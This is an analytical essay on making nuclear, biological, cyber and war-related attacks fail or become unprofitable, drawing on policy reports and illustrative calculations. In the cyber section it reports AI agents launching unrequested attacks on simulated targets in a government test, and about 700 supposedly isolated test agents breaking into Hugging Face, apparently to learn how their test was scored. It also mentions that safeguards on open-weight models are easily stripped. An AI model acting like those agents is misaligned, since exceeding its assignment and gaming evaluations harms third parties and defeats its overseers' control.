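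Bostrom argues that it would be sensible to discourage research on laser isotope separation, a method of enriching uranium with lasers. Any technology for making weapons material with less energy or a smaller plant would weaken an important barrier. In the decision rule, such a technology would lower C, the cost of trying. A smaller plant would also be easier to hide, which lowers q, the chance of punishment. Bostrom doubts that slightly cheaper nuclear energy would compensate for this, and thinks the world would probably be better off if enrichment became harder and more expensive.

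The benefit of cheaper uranium enrichment looks small. If enrichment makes up 5 percent of the cost of nuclear electricity, halving the cost of enrichment would make the electricity only 2.5 percent cheaper. It would also halve the cost of one of the hardest steps towards a bomb. AI that speeds up engineering in general could speed up work on enrichment too, so developers and governments would have to decide which energy research they don't want it to help with.

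Governments can also design the nuclear fuel cycle, which runs from mining uranium to disposing of waste, so that material is hard to divert to weapons. They can choose reactors and fuels that leave little weapons-usable material at any stage, and make the rest easy for inspectors to track. A country can buy its fuel from abroad and send the used fuel back, so it doesn't need its own enrichment plant. The International Atomic Energy Agency keeps a reserve of uranium for reactor fuel in Kazakhstan for countries whose normal supply fails. Many research reactors that once ran on weapons-grade uranium now use fuel that is unsuitable for a bomb.

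These designs can make an enrichment plant unnecessary for a country that only wants electricity. But none of this stops a state that builds a secret plant or expels the inspectors. Many governments also regard enrichment as part of their right to peaceful nuclear energy under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Cheap solar power and batteries could strengthen that effect. Way and colleagues found that replacing fossil fuels mainly with nuclear power would cost about $25 trillion more than continuing to rely on fossil fuels, at the 1.4 percent discount rate. If that is even roughly right, fewer countries will have an economic reason to enrich uranium, and a country that does so anyway will find it harder to pass off a weapons programme as an energy policy. It might still have an honest reason, such as long, dark winters or fear of losing foreign supplies, so inspectors would have to find out what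 the enrichment plant was for.

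## Can engineered pandemics be made to fail?

A biological weapons programme can look like ordinary medical research, so it is harder to recognise than a large, unusual facility such as an enrichment plant. The Biological Weapons Convention has prohibited these weapons since 1975 but has no inspectors. Nathan Paxton and Jaime Yassif's introduction to *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, a collection of essays from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), cites a study of 44 countries suspected of pursuing biological weapons since 1915. Eighteen of them probably never had a programme and three only considered one, so the suspicion was wrong in nearly half the cases.

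Governments that cannot reliably find these weapons can still try to make them fail. To cause a pandemic, an attacker has to obtain knowledge and materials, then release a pathogen. The pathogen then has to spread from person to person and make people seriously ill. Defenders can intervene at each stage, and measures against spread and illness also protect people from natural outbreaks.

### How much does AI help a beginner?

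AI companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and some restrict their biological tools. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* reports that Anthropic does not offer protein design for general use in its most capable model. Such controls are weak for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's research on AI and biology, found that removing these models' safeguards was cheap and easy. But she points out in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that getting information from a model is only a small step towards an attack.

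The laboratory work is much harder to learn from a screen. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they used is not known to cause disease. In the trial, 76 participants could use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

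Four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) completed the core tasks. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. With only nine successes, the result is compatible both with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters and with AI making success 2.6 times as likely. A trial would need roughly 350 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6 to 12 percent.

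Other results from the trial suggest that AI helped a little. At 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group succeeded than of the other group. In an analysis they added afterwards, the researchers pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups still rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

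These models are now more than a year old, and nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with newer ones. Tests run entirely on computers show much larger gains. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised beginners' accuracy from about 5 percent to more than 17 percent. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an update to an American programme for biodefence technology, reports that people with modest scientific training write much stronger plans for acquiring a biological weapon with a frontier model. But the earlier laboratory trial is the best evidence so far that many of them could not carry out those plans.

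The rarity of biological attacks is weak evidence that AI could safely give many more people the skills to carry one out. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that the United States produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biology and biomedicine every year, while biological attacks remain extremely rare. At that rate, about 250,000 people earn such a degree in 25 years. If one person in a million belongs to Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, we should expect 0.25 such people in this group, so the rarity of attacks is unsurprising. If AI gave the same abilities to 100 million people, the expected number would be 100.

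### Who has to screen orders for DNA?

Laboratories can order DNA from companies that make it to specification. Companies that screen orders check the requested sequence, and preferably the customer too, before shipping. Screening can stop an attacker who has no other source of DNA, and it makes an attack harder for one who does.

Most DNA synthesis companies that screen orders compare each one with a list of known pathogens and toxins. A list can't contain a threat that nobody has seen before, and the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense considers this approach increasingly insufficient now that AI can design new proteins. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, recommends that companies use AI to predict what a sequence would do, whether or not it resembles anything on the list.

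False alarms could be a problem for this approach. Suppose companies receive a million orders a year, ten of them malicious, and the software wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless ones. Staff would have to review about 10,000 false alarms to find the ten malicious orders. Checking customers helps, because a well-known vaccine laboratory often has an obvious reason for an unusual order.

American law on screening is still patchy:

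- **Researchers with federal money** must buy from companies that follow federal screening standards. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a new policy for this group as workable.
- **Anyone who holds a pathogen or toxin on the federal "select agent" list** must follow strict rules on safety and security, whoever pays for the work. These rules cover possession, use and transfer of the listed agents, and do not require DNA companies to screen their orders.
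- **DNA companies selling to privately funded customers in the United States** have no general duty to screen. Many follow an industry protocol or government guidance, but both are voluntary.

On 29 January 2026, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill to close this gap, the U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). According to the National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026), the bill would direct the Secretary of Commerce to make companies screen orders and customers. PolicyRisk's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* adds that companies would face audits and could be fined up to $750,000. The bill went to committee, and NTI still describes universal screening as something for Congress to enact.

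Support for mandatory screening is unusually broad. HEAL Security's *Open Letter* describes an appeal of 3 June 2026 whose supporters include the heads of the major AI companies, AI sceptics and biologists. An American law could also affect other countries. Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* says that the Cotton bill would cover every company selling to American customers. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) argues that such conditions could spread screening to other countries without a treaty, because foreign companies want access to the American market. The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand have their own initiatives.

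### Noticing an attack early

Some warning signs appear before a pathogen is released. Two of the nine measures that RAND (2026) recommended in August concern these signs: monitoring how people use AI models, and sharing suspicious patterns between companies and governments. Homeland Security News Wire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* explains that an attacker may deal with several AI companies and suppliers, each of which sees only ambiguous activity. Combining their information reveals the pattern, but it also requires collecting information about many innocent customers.

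After a release, health officials need to notice the pathogen before hospitals fill up. Laboratories can test sewage for particular viruses, but each test finds only what it was designed to find. Metagenomic sequencing reads fragments of all the genetic material in a sample, so it can pick up a pathogen that nobody expected. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want Congress to require a nationwide monitoring system based on this method, with legal standards for coverage and speed. AI could help sort through the enormous amount of harmless genetic material and flag a sequence that is becoming more common.

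Early detection is valuable because infections multiply. If they triple every five days, raising the alarm fifteen days sooner means that 27 times fewer people are infected when the response begins. But because the outbreak grows so fast, a system that is ten times more sensitive detects it only about ten days earlier. If infections grew by half every five days instead of tripling, the same improvement would gain about 28 days. Anything that slows the spread therefore makes monitoring more useful.

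### How much transmission has to stop?

Epidemiologists use R0 for the average number of people whom one infected person infects when nobody is immune and nobody takes precautions. If protective measures prevent a share e of those infections, the number falls to

R = R0 × (1 − e)

The outbreak shrinks when R is below 1, which requires

e > 1 − 1/R0

If R0 is 3, roughly the value for the original strain of COVID-19, measures have to prevent more than 67 percent of transmission. If R0 is 12, a low estimate for measles, they have to prevent more than 92 percent.

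Cleaner indoor air could supply part of this reduction. Ventilation and filters remove airborne microbes, and ultraviolet lamps inactivate them. Conventional germicidal lamps can injure eyes and skin, so installers keep the light away from people, usually near the ceiling. Far-ultraviolet light has a shorter wavelength, around 222 nanometres, and hardly penetrates beyond the outer layer of dead skin cells, so it can be used in occupied rooms within exposure limits. In 2022 British and American researchers used it to reduce the airborne bacteria in a room-sized chamber by about 98 percent. However, few buildings have these lamps, they can produce ozone, and there is much less evidence on how many infections they prevent in ordinary use.

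Lamps would reduce infections across a population by much less than they reduce airborne microbes in a test chamber. Suppose a classroom's ventilation changes the air twice an hour, and new lamps remove microbes as fast as ten more air changes an hour would. The concentration of microbes in the air falls to 2/12 of its former level, a cut of 83 percent. If half of all infections come from the shared air of such rooms, and the rest happen at home or at close range, installing lamps in every such room would prevent about 42 percent of infections.

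Protective equipment can reduce transmission further. A well-fitting respirator filters out nearly all airborne particles, but only while someone is wearing it. Many hospitals ran short of disposable respirators in 2020. Reusable ones last for years, so governments could stockpile enough for the workers who keep hospitals, power stations and food supplies running. They could then work safely while others stay at home.

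The table combines these measures with testing and a vaccine. All the reductions are illustrative, and the one for cleaner air comes from the classroom example. Each reduction applies to the transmission that remains after the measures above it.

| Measure added | Cut in remaining transmission | R if R0 = 3 | R if R0 = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.0 | 12.0 |
| Cleaner indoor air | 42% | 1.7 | 7.0 |
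| Respirators and masks | 30% | 1.2 | 4.9 |
| Testing and isolation | 25% | 0.9 | 3.7 |
| Vaccine | 75% | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The cuts multiply, so the first three together prevent only about 70 percent of transmission, even though they add up to 97 percent. That is enough to stop the disease with an R0 of 3. For the other disease, R falls only just below 1 even with the vaccine.

Measures can also overlap. If people wear masks mainly in offices that already have clean air, the masks prevent fewer infections than estimated in the table. If half of all infections happen at home, where people do not wear masks or install lamps, even perfect protection everywhere else would only reduce R from 3 to 1.5.

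AI adds less at this stage than at the others. It could help engineers design cheaper lamps or control a building's ventilation, but people still have to install the equipment and persuade others to wear masks. But if lamps and filters are already running, they work against an airborne pathogen before anyone has identified it.

### Can a vaccine arrive in time?

Vaccines can reduce both spread and illness, while treatments can save people who have caught the disease. Designing a vaccine is already fast. The first volunteer received an experimental COVID-19 vaccine about nine weeks after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020. But British and American regulators did not authorise the first vaccines until December, after large trials. An international coalition has since adopted the goal of having a vaccine ready for authorisation within 100 days of identifying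 a new threat.

Whether 100 days is fast enough depends on how quickly the disease spreads. Suppose each round of infection takes five days. If R is 3, the outbreak grows from 100 new infections per round to a million in about six weeks, so the vaccine comes too late. If R is 1.5, the same growth takes nearly four months, and at 1.2 it takes more than eight. Clean air and masks can therefore be worth having even if they don't bring R below 1.

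Sherwood-Randall and colleagues propose preparing prototype vaccines for the virus families most likely to cause a serious epidemic, and paying major hospitals to keep clinical trial teams ready. The Commission wants AI to help find countermeasures and choose the most promising ones to test. These proposals complement each other, because AI can produce many more candidates than hospitals can now test. But vaccines have a weakness that clean air does not, because an attacker who knows which diseases a country has prepared for can choose a different one.

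### Would states give up weapons that reliably fail?

A state that expects its biological weapon to fail has little reason to build it. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues base their strategy of "deterrence by resilience" on this idea, aiming to reduce adversaries' confidence that an attack will succeed, spread widely or bring any strategic advantage. They contrast it with deterrence by denial and by punishment, but their definition of denial includes stopping an adversary from achieving its objectives, so resilience and denial overlap heavily. Their main addition to denial is an emphasis on recovery, because an attacker has less to gain from a country that gets back to normal quickly.

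In the NTI collection, Jaime Yassif, Shayna Korol and Angela Kane write that a state might want biological weapons because it is suspicious of other states' programmes, hopes to carry out a deniable attack, or wants a cheaper deterrent than nuclear weapons. Reliable defences weaken all three motives. A country that can protect itself has less to fear from a rival's programme, an attack that fails brings no gain, and a weapon that would fail does not deter anyone.

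Yassif, Korol and Kane put more weight on identifying who is responsible. They recommend greater transparency about biological research, better attribution (tracing an attack or outbreak to its source) and real penalties for states that break the rules. These measures complement defence. Suppose a government values a successful attack at 1,000, a programme costs 50, exposure would mean a loss of 500, and the government's best alternative is worth nothing. If the chance of exposure is 10 percent, it goes ahead when the chance of success is above 10 percent. If better attribution raises the chance of exposure to 40 percent, it goes ahead only when the chance of success is above 25 percent, so considerably weaker defences can still deter it.

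Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley objects in the same collection that biological defences are generally weak at present, and that relying on them for deterrence could encourage states and terrorists to seek biological weapons. She would rather emphasise how costly and unrewarding it is to try to obtain them. Yassif and her co-authors add that COVID-19 may have made biological weapons more attractive by showing how much damage a pandemic can do. This is a good objection to announcing a deterrent before it works, but a much weaker one to building the defences.

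States may have little use for a pandemic weapon anyway. Emma Curran and Nir Eyal argue in another NTI essay that the most transmissible pathogens are too hard to control to serve as a weapon or a deterrent. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2024) also considers large attacks by states unlikely because the weapons are unwieldy and imprecise. But these arguments are weaker when one country has vaccinated its own people and is therefore much better protected than the rest.

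The main proposals from NTI, the Belfer Center, RAND and the Commission differ in where they expect an attack to fail.

| Proposal | Main aim | Main methods |
|---|---|---|
| Yassif, Korol and Kane (NTI) | Make states decide against having the weapons | Transparency, attribution, accountability |
| Sherwood-Randall and colleagues (Belfer Center) | Limit the damage and recover quickly | Prevention, monitoring, attribution, emergency production, faster trials |
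| RAND | Put obstacles along the whole path to an attack | Three controls on information and AI tools, one on materials, two to detect misuse, three to deter |
| Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense | Develop the technology for defence | AI for surveillance, diagnosis, treatments, attribution and screening |

RAND says most explicitly that different attackers call for different measures. Controls on materials may make a lone individual give up or fail, but a state can probably get around them, so it has to be deterred by the expectation of serious consequences or a poor result. RAND's three deterrent measures (early warning, attribution and rapid outbreak response) are meant to create that expectation. Its nine measures unfortunately leave out permanently cleaner indoor air, which needs neither a warning nor an emergency decision.

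In RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), Guerra explains that RAND's strategy focuses on events at least ten times the scale of COVID-19. COVID-19 caused about 7 million confirmed deaths, so the threshold is around 70 million deaths. That is less than 1 percent of the world's population, far below the 15 percent at which Bostrom would call civilization devastated.

### What the defences may not stop

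Deterrence does not work on people who want a catastrophe for its own sake. Yassif and her co-authors quote an estimate that the world once had 3,000 named apocalyptic groups. One such group, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, attempted several large biological attacks in the 1990s and failed. Yassif and her co-authors recommend denying such groups access to materials, equipment and expertise. If that fails, only measures that defeat the attack itself can help, and they have to work against every attempt.

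Defences also have to reach almost everyone. Suppose rich countries bring R down to 0.8 while it stays at 3 elsewhere. The disease keeps spreading in the unprotected countries, and travellers carry it abroad. Each imported case then leads to an average of five infections in the protected country, counting the traveller, before the chain dies out. The rich countries may be able to tolerate that, but the others face the full pandemic. Gaps weaken controls on materials even more, since an attacker can buy from a country that does not require screening. RAND finds that several of its measures lose their effectiveness if the United States acts alone.

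Biology may favour the attacker. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues call the present situation "offense-dominant", because pathogens copy themselves while defence is scattered, expensive and slow to react. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* summarises an earlier RAND analysis that reached a similar conclusion. That analysis found only one advantage for defenders, better access to money, equipment and open science, and AI could erode it.

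Self-replication helps an attacker only while R is above 1. Below that, even a large release dies out. If an attacker infects 1,000 people and R is 0.5, about 2,000 people are infected in total. If R is 0.9, the total is 10,000, which is terrible but not a pandemic. Moderate investment in defence may therefore leave an attacker with most of the advantage, while somewhat more could remove it. The cost of bringing R below 1 depends mostly on R0, and an attacker has every reason to choose a pathogen with a high R0.

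AI's effect on attackers' choice of pathogen is still uncertain. War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* argues that AI tools can help moderately skilled people modify existing viruses but can't invent entirely new ones that infect people. On this view, the best protection against AI-assisted attacks is being able to stop pandemics of known viruses. Scientists have already used AI to design new viruses that infect bacteria, so this limit may not last. Guerra told Axios in August that "luckily most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed".

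For some hazards, there may be no good defence. The molecules of life have a handedness, like left and right gloves, and every known organism uses the same version. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has yet made, would use the opposite one. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that human, animal and plant immune systems might fail to recognise mirror bacteria, and that natural predators might not keep them in check. Doctors might find drugs for some patients, but nobody could treat every forest and field. The bacteria could also persist in soil and water and infect people from there, so bringing R below 1 between people would not end the danger.

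The scientists recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria and that funders refuse to support such work. They thought the ability to make them was probably at least a decade away and would require large investments and major technical advances. This gives governments an opportunity they don't have with natural pathogens, because a few funders and laboratories can still prevent mirror bacteria from being created. The opportunity may not last, since AI could speed up the research. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues report that in July 2026, researchers at the University of Minnesota announced a synthetic cell of ordinary handedness that could grow, copy its genome and divide.

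## Can computer attacks be made impossible or too costly?

Every flaw in a computer program is something that people or their tools put there, usually by accident, and can in principle take out. This makes software a better candidate than biology for making some attacks infeasible. Engineers pursue three different aims:

- **Remove a class of flaw by design.** Programmers use a language that does not allow a particular kind of mistake.
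- **Prove that a program is correct.** In formal verification, a computer checks a mathematical proof that the program does what its specification requires.
- **Find and repair flaws first.** Defenders search existing code for mistakes and fix them before attackers can use them.

The first two can make certain attacks infeasible. Finding and repairing flaws usually only makes attacks more expensive.

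### Removing a class of flaw

In older programming languages such as C and C++, a small mistake can let a program read or write memory it should not, and an attacker can sometimes exploit this to take control of the machine. Memory-safe languages such as Rust and Java prevent nearly all such mistakes.

Google now writes much of the new code for its Android phone software in Rust. Vander Stoep (2025) reports in *Rust in Android* that memory-safety flaws fell below 20 percent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2025, compared with an industry norm of about 70 percent. Google had found one such flaw in roughly 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines, and fixed it before release. Its C and C++ code has historically had about 1,000 per million lines.

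These are Google's own figures, and researchers have had much longer to find flaws in the older code. But the Rust code would have to contain about 5,000 undiscovered flaws to be as bad as the older code, so the difference is probably real and very large. Rust does not rule out these flaws entirely, because about 4 percent of the Rust code is in "unsafe" sections, where programmers can bypass some of the checks, for example to control hardware directly.

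For new code, the safer language seems to save time. Rust changes spend about 25 percent less time in review than C++ changes, and Google has to undo medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. Old code is a bigger problem because somebody has to rewrite it. In 2024, DARPA, the American defence research agency, started a programme to translate C into Rust automatically. There is still little public evidence that AI can do this reliably for large systems, and a translation that removes memory flaws can introduce other mistakes.

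Memory safety also does not prevent other kinds of flaw. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) describes the 2017 attack on Equifax, an American credit-reporting company. Java is memory-safe, but the attackers got in through a flaw in software for building Java web applications and stole records on about 148 million people.

### What does a proof cover?

The best-known proof about a working system shows that about 8,700 lines of C in seL4 do what the specification requires. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs can access. That code has no buffer overflows (a common memory flaw) for an attacker to exploit.

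The proof holds only under the assumptions listed in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*. The hardware must work as expected and must not have been tampered with. About 340 lines of low-level code on ARM processors and 1,200 lines of start-up code must be correct. Other devices in the computer must not overwrite the kernel's memory. The proof that secrets do not leak also leaves out timing, so an attacker might still learn something by measuring how long an operation takes.

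A specification can also be wrong. If it only requires a sorting program to produce a list in alphabetical order, a program that always produces an empty list meets it. More generally, users may expect things that nobody has written down, a limitation that the seL4 project acknowledges in its own proofs.

A test in April 2026 showed how much these gaps matter. Ten AI agents had written lean-zip, a file-compression program, and proved it correct in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. One of the main theorems is that compressing a file smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original. A program that compressed nothing would also satisfy this theorem alone. The theorem also covers only files that lean-zip has compressed, whereas an attacker would send a malformed file.

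kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how another AI agent attacked lean-zip with 105 million automated tests. It found no memory flaws in the program's own code. It did find a flaw in a part that nobody had tried to prove, and another in the underlying software that every Lean program relies on. The proof therefore worked very well where it applied, and the remaining weaknesses were just outside it.

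The proof checker can be wrong too. In July 2026, two updates to Lean fixed flaws that could make it accept a false theorem. According to Lean (2026), a researcher found one of them with the help of an AI model. Exploiting either flaw required a deliberately malicious program, so proofs written in good faith are probably unaffected. A second, independent checker offers some protection, but Lean warns that an attacker could have combined one of these flaws with a separate flaw in such a checker.

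Proofs about software can't stop an employee from giving a password to a convincing caller. A physical security key can help because it only logs in to the genuine website, so a fake site gets nothing it can use. Google said in 2018 that nobody had tricked any of its more than 85,000 employees into giving up access to a work account since it began requiring these keys in early 2017.

### Can AI make proofs cheap?

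The original seL4 proof took about 20 person-years, or one person-year for every 435 lines of code. At that rate, verifying the 5 million lines of Rust in Android would take about 11,500 person-years.

AI is starting to reduce this cost. In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model small enough to run on an organisation's own computers. It proved 51.67 percent of the 660 theorems they tested it on from the seL4 project. The best earlier result was 27.06 percent, though on a different selection of theorems.

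Proving half of the theorems was less than half of the work, because people had already decided which theorems were worth proving and had given the model the definitions and intermediate results it needed. The theorems it failed to prove were probably also harder than the ones it proved. Even if AI halved the total effort, Android's Rust code would still take more than 5,000 person-years to verify.

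Engineers are therefore starting with small programs that a lot of other software depends on. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes a method for verifying encryption code that companies already use. Software tools translate the Rust code into Lean, and AI systems then help prove that it matches a mathematical specification. Microsoft has also rewritten its main encryption library in Rust, and engineers are verifying that code in Lean as its programmers wrote it, according to the Lean project.

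Encryption suits this approach because mathematicians can state exactly what the code should do. A complete specification for a hospital's booking system is much harder to write. But a hospital could run its booking system on a verified kernel, so that an attacker who breaks into the booking system can't reach the patient records. This makes one consequence of the attack infeasible, even if the attack succeeds.

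### Why finding flaws falls short of impossibility

Suppose a program has 100 flaws and defenders find each one with probability 0.99, independently of the others. The chance that none remains is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 percent. If they find each one with probability 0.999, the chance is 90 percent.

The last column of the table assumes that an attacker has to get through three separate programs, each with 100 flaws, and needs one remaining flaw in each.

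| Chance of finding each flaw | Expected number left per program | Chance that none is left in one program | Chance that all three programs have one left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.003% | almost 100% |
| 0.99 | 1 | 37% | 25% |
| 0.999 | 0.1 | 90% | 0.09% |
| 0.9999 | 0.01 | 99% | 0.0001% |

Layers of defence help this much only if they are independent. If all three programs share a faulty component, an attacker may be able to use that one flaw to get through all of them.

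The number of flaws matters as much as the chance of finding each one. If software has 1,000 flaws and defenders have a 99.9 percent chance of finding each, they have only a 37 percent chance of finding them all. Defenders don't know how many flaws they started with, so they can't tell when they have found them all, and the next update may add more. A memory-safe language, by contrast, keeps one kind of flaw out of future code as well.

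### What AI has done for defenders

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge tested whether AI systems could find and repair flaws without human help. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' systems worked for about 143 hours on real open-source programs in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems together found 54 (86 percent) and repaired 43 (68 percent). They took 45 minutes on average to submit a repair, and each task cost about $152. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted.

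Many of the planted flaws were fairly easy to find. Zhang, Park and colleagues later found 34 of the 63 with ordinary automated testing that used no AI (*SoK*, 2026). Several of these researchers work at the winning team's university. AI did help, since six of the seven systems each found between 7 and 16 flaws that this testing had missed. Zhang and colleagues also count 25 real flaws instead of 18.

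The repairs were less reliable than the totals suggest. Zhang and colleagues report that 16 to 21 percent of the repairs from the two highest-scoring systems were wrong. They also tried two simpler AI tools, and experts rejected 38 to 46 percent of those tools' repairs that had passed every automatic check. Some repairs stopped a crash without removing its cause, and one put the wrong colours at the edges of images. Newer models would probably do better, but a bad repair can be worse than none if it convinces defenders that the problem is fixed.

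All seven teams published their systems, but *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that hardly anyone else could use them, because they depended on the competition's cloud computers, which no longer exist. After Chin and colleagues adapted the winning system to run elsewhere, it found ten previously unknown flaws in eight projects. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the finalists found 83 more in paid follow-up work that ended in March 2026.

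Since then, AI companies have begun giving defenders early access to their strongest models. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave partners such as Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation access to Claude Mythos Preview, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic*. About a month later, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the company and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. It said the main constraint had shifted from finding flaws to verifying, disclosing and repairing them.

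In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier objected that almost none of the flaws had been repaired and that Anthropic had released too little information for anyone to check its claims. The security company VulnCheck later examined Anthropic's public list of findings. Five months into the project, the list had 202 repaired flaws in 113 software projects, and even more entries that were duplicates or that Anthropic had withdrawn. VulnCheck therefore doubts Anthropic's claim that 91.4 percent of its findings are genuine. The 202 repairs suggest that repair is much slower than discovery, although they cannot be compared directly with the 10,000 flaws because the list includes only those that Anthropic has disclosed.

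Smaller firms can benefit from early access too. The security company Trail of Bits used OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber to test zlib, a compression library that a huge number of programs rely on. The company's *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* (2026) reports that although zlib already had automated tests, the model found bugs by designing tests of a different kind. Lean-zip does the same job as zlib, and a similar effort found no memory flaws in its own code. The tests were too different for a fair comparison, but they do suggest that proof can prevent flaws that years of repair have failed to remove.

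### What AI can do for attackers

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has also found that models' ability to carry out cyberattacks is growing quickly. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) found that models were outperforming the earlier trend on the institute's cyber tasks. It also estimated that the length of software tasks that models can complete with 80 percent reliability doubles about every 4.2 months.

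In September, The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reported that the institute had tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2 percent of runs, the model completed an attack that nobody had asked for, on simulated targets outside its assignment. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3 percent. The tests didn't measure how often the public version, which has safeguards, would do this, but they show that an AI system can attack without a malicious user telling it to.

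This had already happened outside a simulation. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cyber ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to understand how the test was scored.

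The threat of punishment can work only on the people who build and run an AI agent, because no court can jail the agent itself. Having nothing worth stealing wouldn't have protected Hugging Face either, because the agents that attacked it were not after money. Defenders need to make attacks by such agents fail.

### Who becomes worth attacking

Most criminals want money. Suppose an attack on a company costs $10,000, mostly in skilled labour, and has a 5 percent chance of success. If we ignore punishment and other ways to earn a living, the attack is profitable only if success would bring in more than $200,000. If AI cuts the cost to $500, that threshold falls to $10,000, and a small business such as a dental practice may become worth attacking. To bring the threshold back up to $200,000, defenders would have to reduce the chance of success to 0.25 percent.

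Murphy and Stone argue that many companies have stayed safe until now because attacks needed skilled people at almost every step, and there were far fewer skilled attackers than vulnerable companies. Many people with the right skills could earn a good living honestly, and some of the rest feared arrest. AI reduces the labour an attack needs and lets less skilled people attempt one. It may also make attackers harder to identify, because investigators often rely on human habits such as working hours and reused code.

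The companies most at risk are those that Murphy and Stone call "trailing-edge organizations", which have old software, few security staff and slow procedures. Murphy and Stone cite a British government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 40 percent used two-factor authentication (a second check besides a password). An American health-research official quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON* said that repairing a flaw takes an average of 491 days in healthcare, compared with 60 to 90 days in other sectors. If the institute's doubling time holds, the length of the software tasks that AI can complete will grow about 14-fold in 491 days.

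Finding flaws faster can leave such organisations worse off for a while. When a supplier publishes a repair, it reveals that older versions have a flaw, and AI can help attackers work out how to exploit that flaw. Suppose a company receives repairs for ten serious flaws a year and takes 60 days to install each one. On average, it has between one and two publicly known, unrepaired flaws at any time. If AI raises the number of repairs to 50 a year, it has about eight. To return to its original exposure, it would have to install each repair within 12 days.

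An attack can also do enormous damage while earning the attackers little. The 2017 WannaCry attack, which investigators attributed to North Korea, locked the files on hundreds of thousands of computers and demanded a ransom. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. Murphy and Stone put the losses at more than $4 billion and the ransom payments at about $250,000, so victims lost roughly $16,000 for every dollar the attackers received. Companies don't bear all of these losses, which gives them less reason to pay for prevention.

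Suppliers can solve part of this problem by installing updates automatically or running the software on their own computers. That protects customers who have no security staff, but it doesn't help with software that a company wrote itself or got from a supplier that has gone out of business. AI could search a company's network for software like this that staff have overlooked. Equifax could have used such a tool in 2017, when its staff installed a security fix on most of their systems within days but missed an old web application. But auditors had advised Equifax years earlier to keep an accurate inventory of its systems and automate its updates, and the company had not done so.

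## Can war and arms races be made unprofitable?

American regulators made Equifax pay for its failures, but no authority above governments can do the same to a country that starts a war. Even the winner of a war suffers losses, so both sides would do better to agree on the likely outcome in advance and skip the fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) set out to explain why rational governments sometimes fail to reach such an agreement. His theory helps identify what AI would have to change to make war unprofitable.

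### When does a deal beat a war?

Suppose countries A and B dispute a territory with a total value of 1. A would win a war with probability 0.6, and the war would cost each side 0.1. Fighting is then worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to B. Any peaceful division that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 is better for both. If p is A's chance of winning and the costs are cA and cB, A's share has to lie between

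p − cA and p + cB

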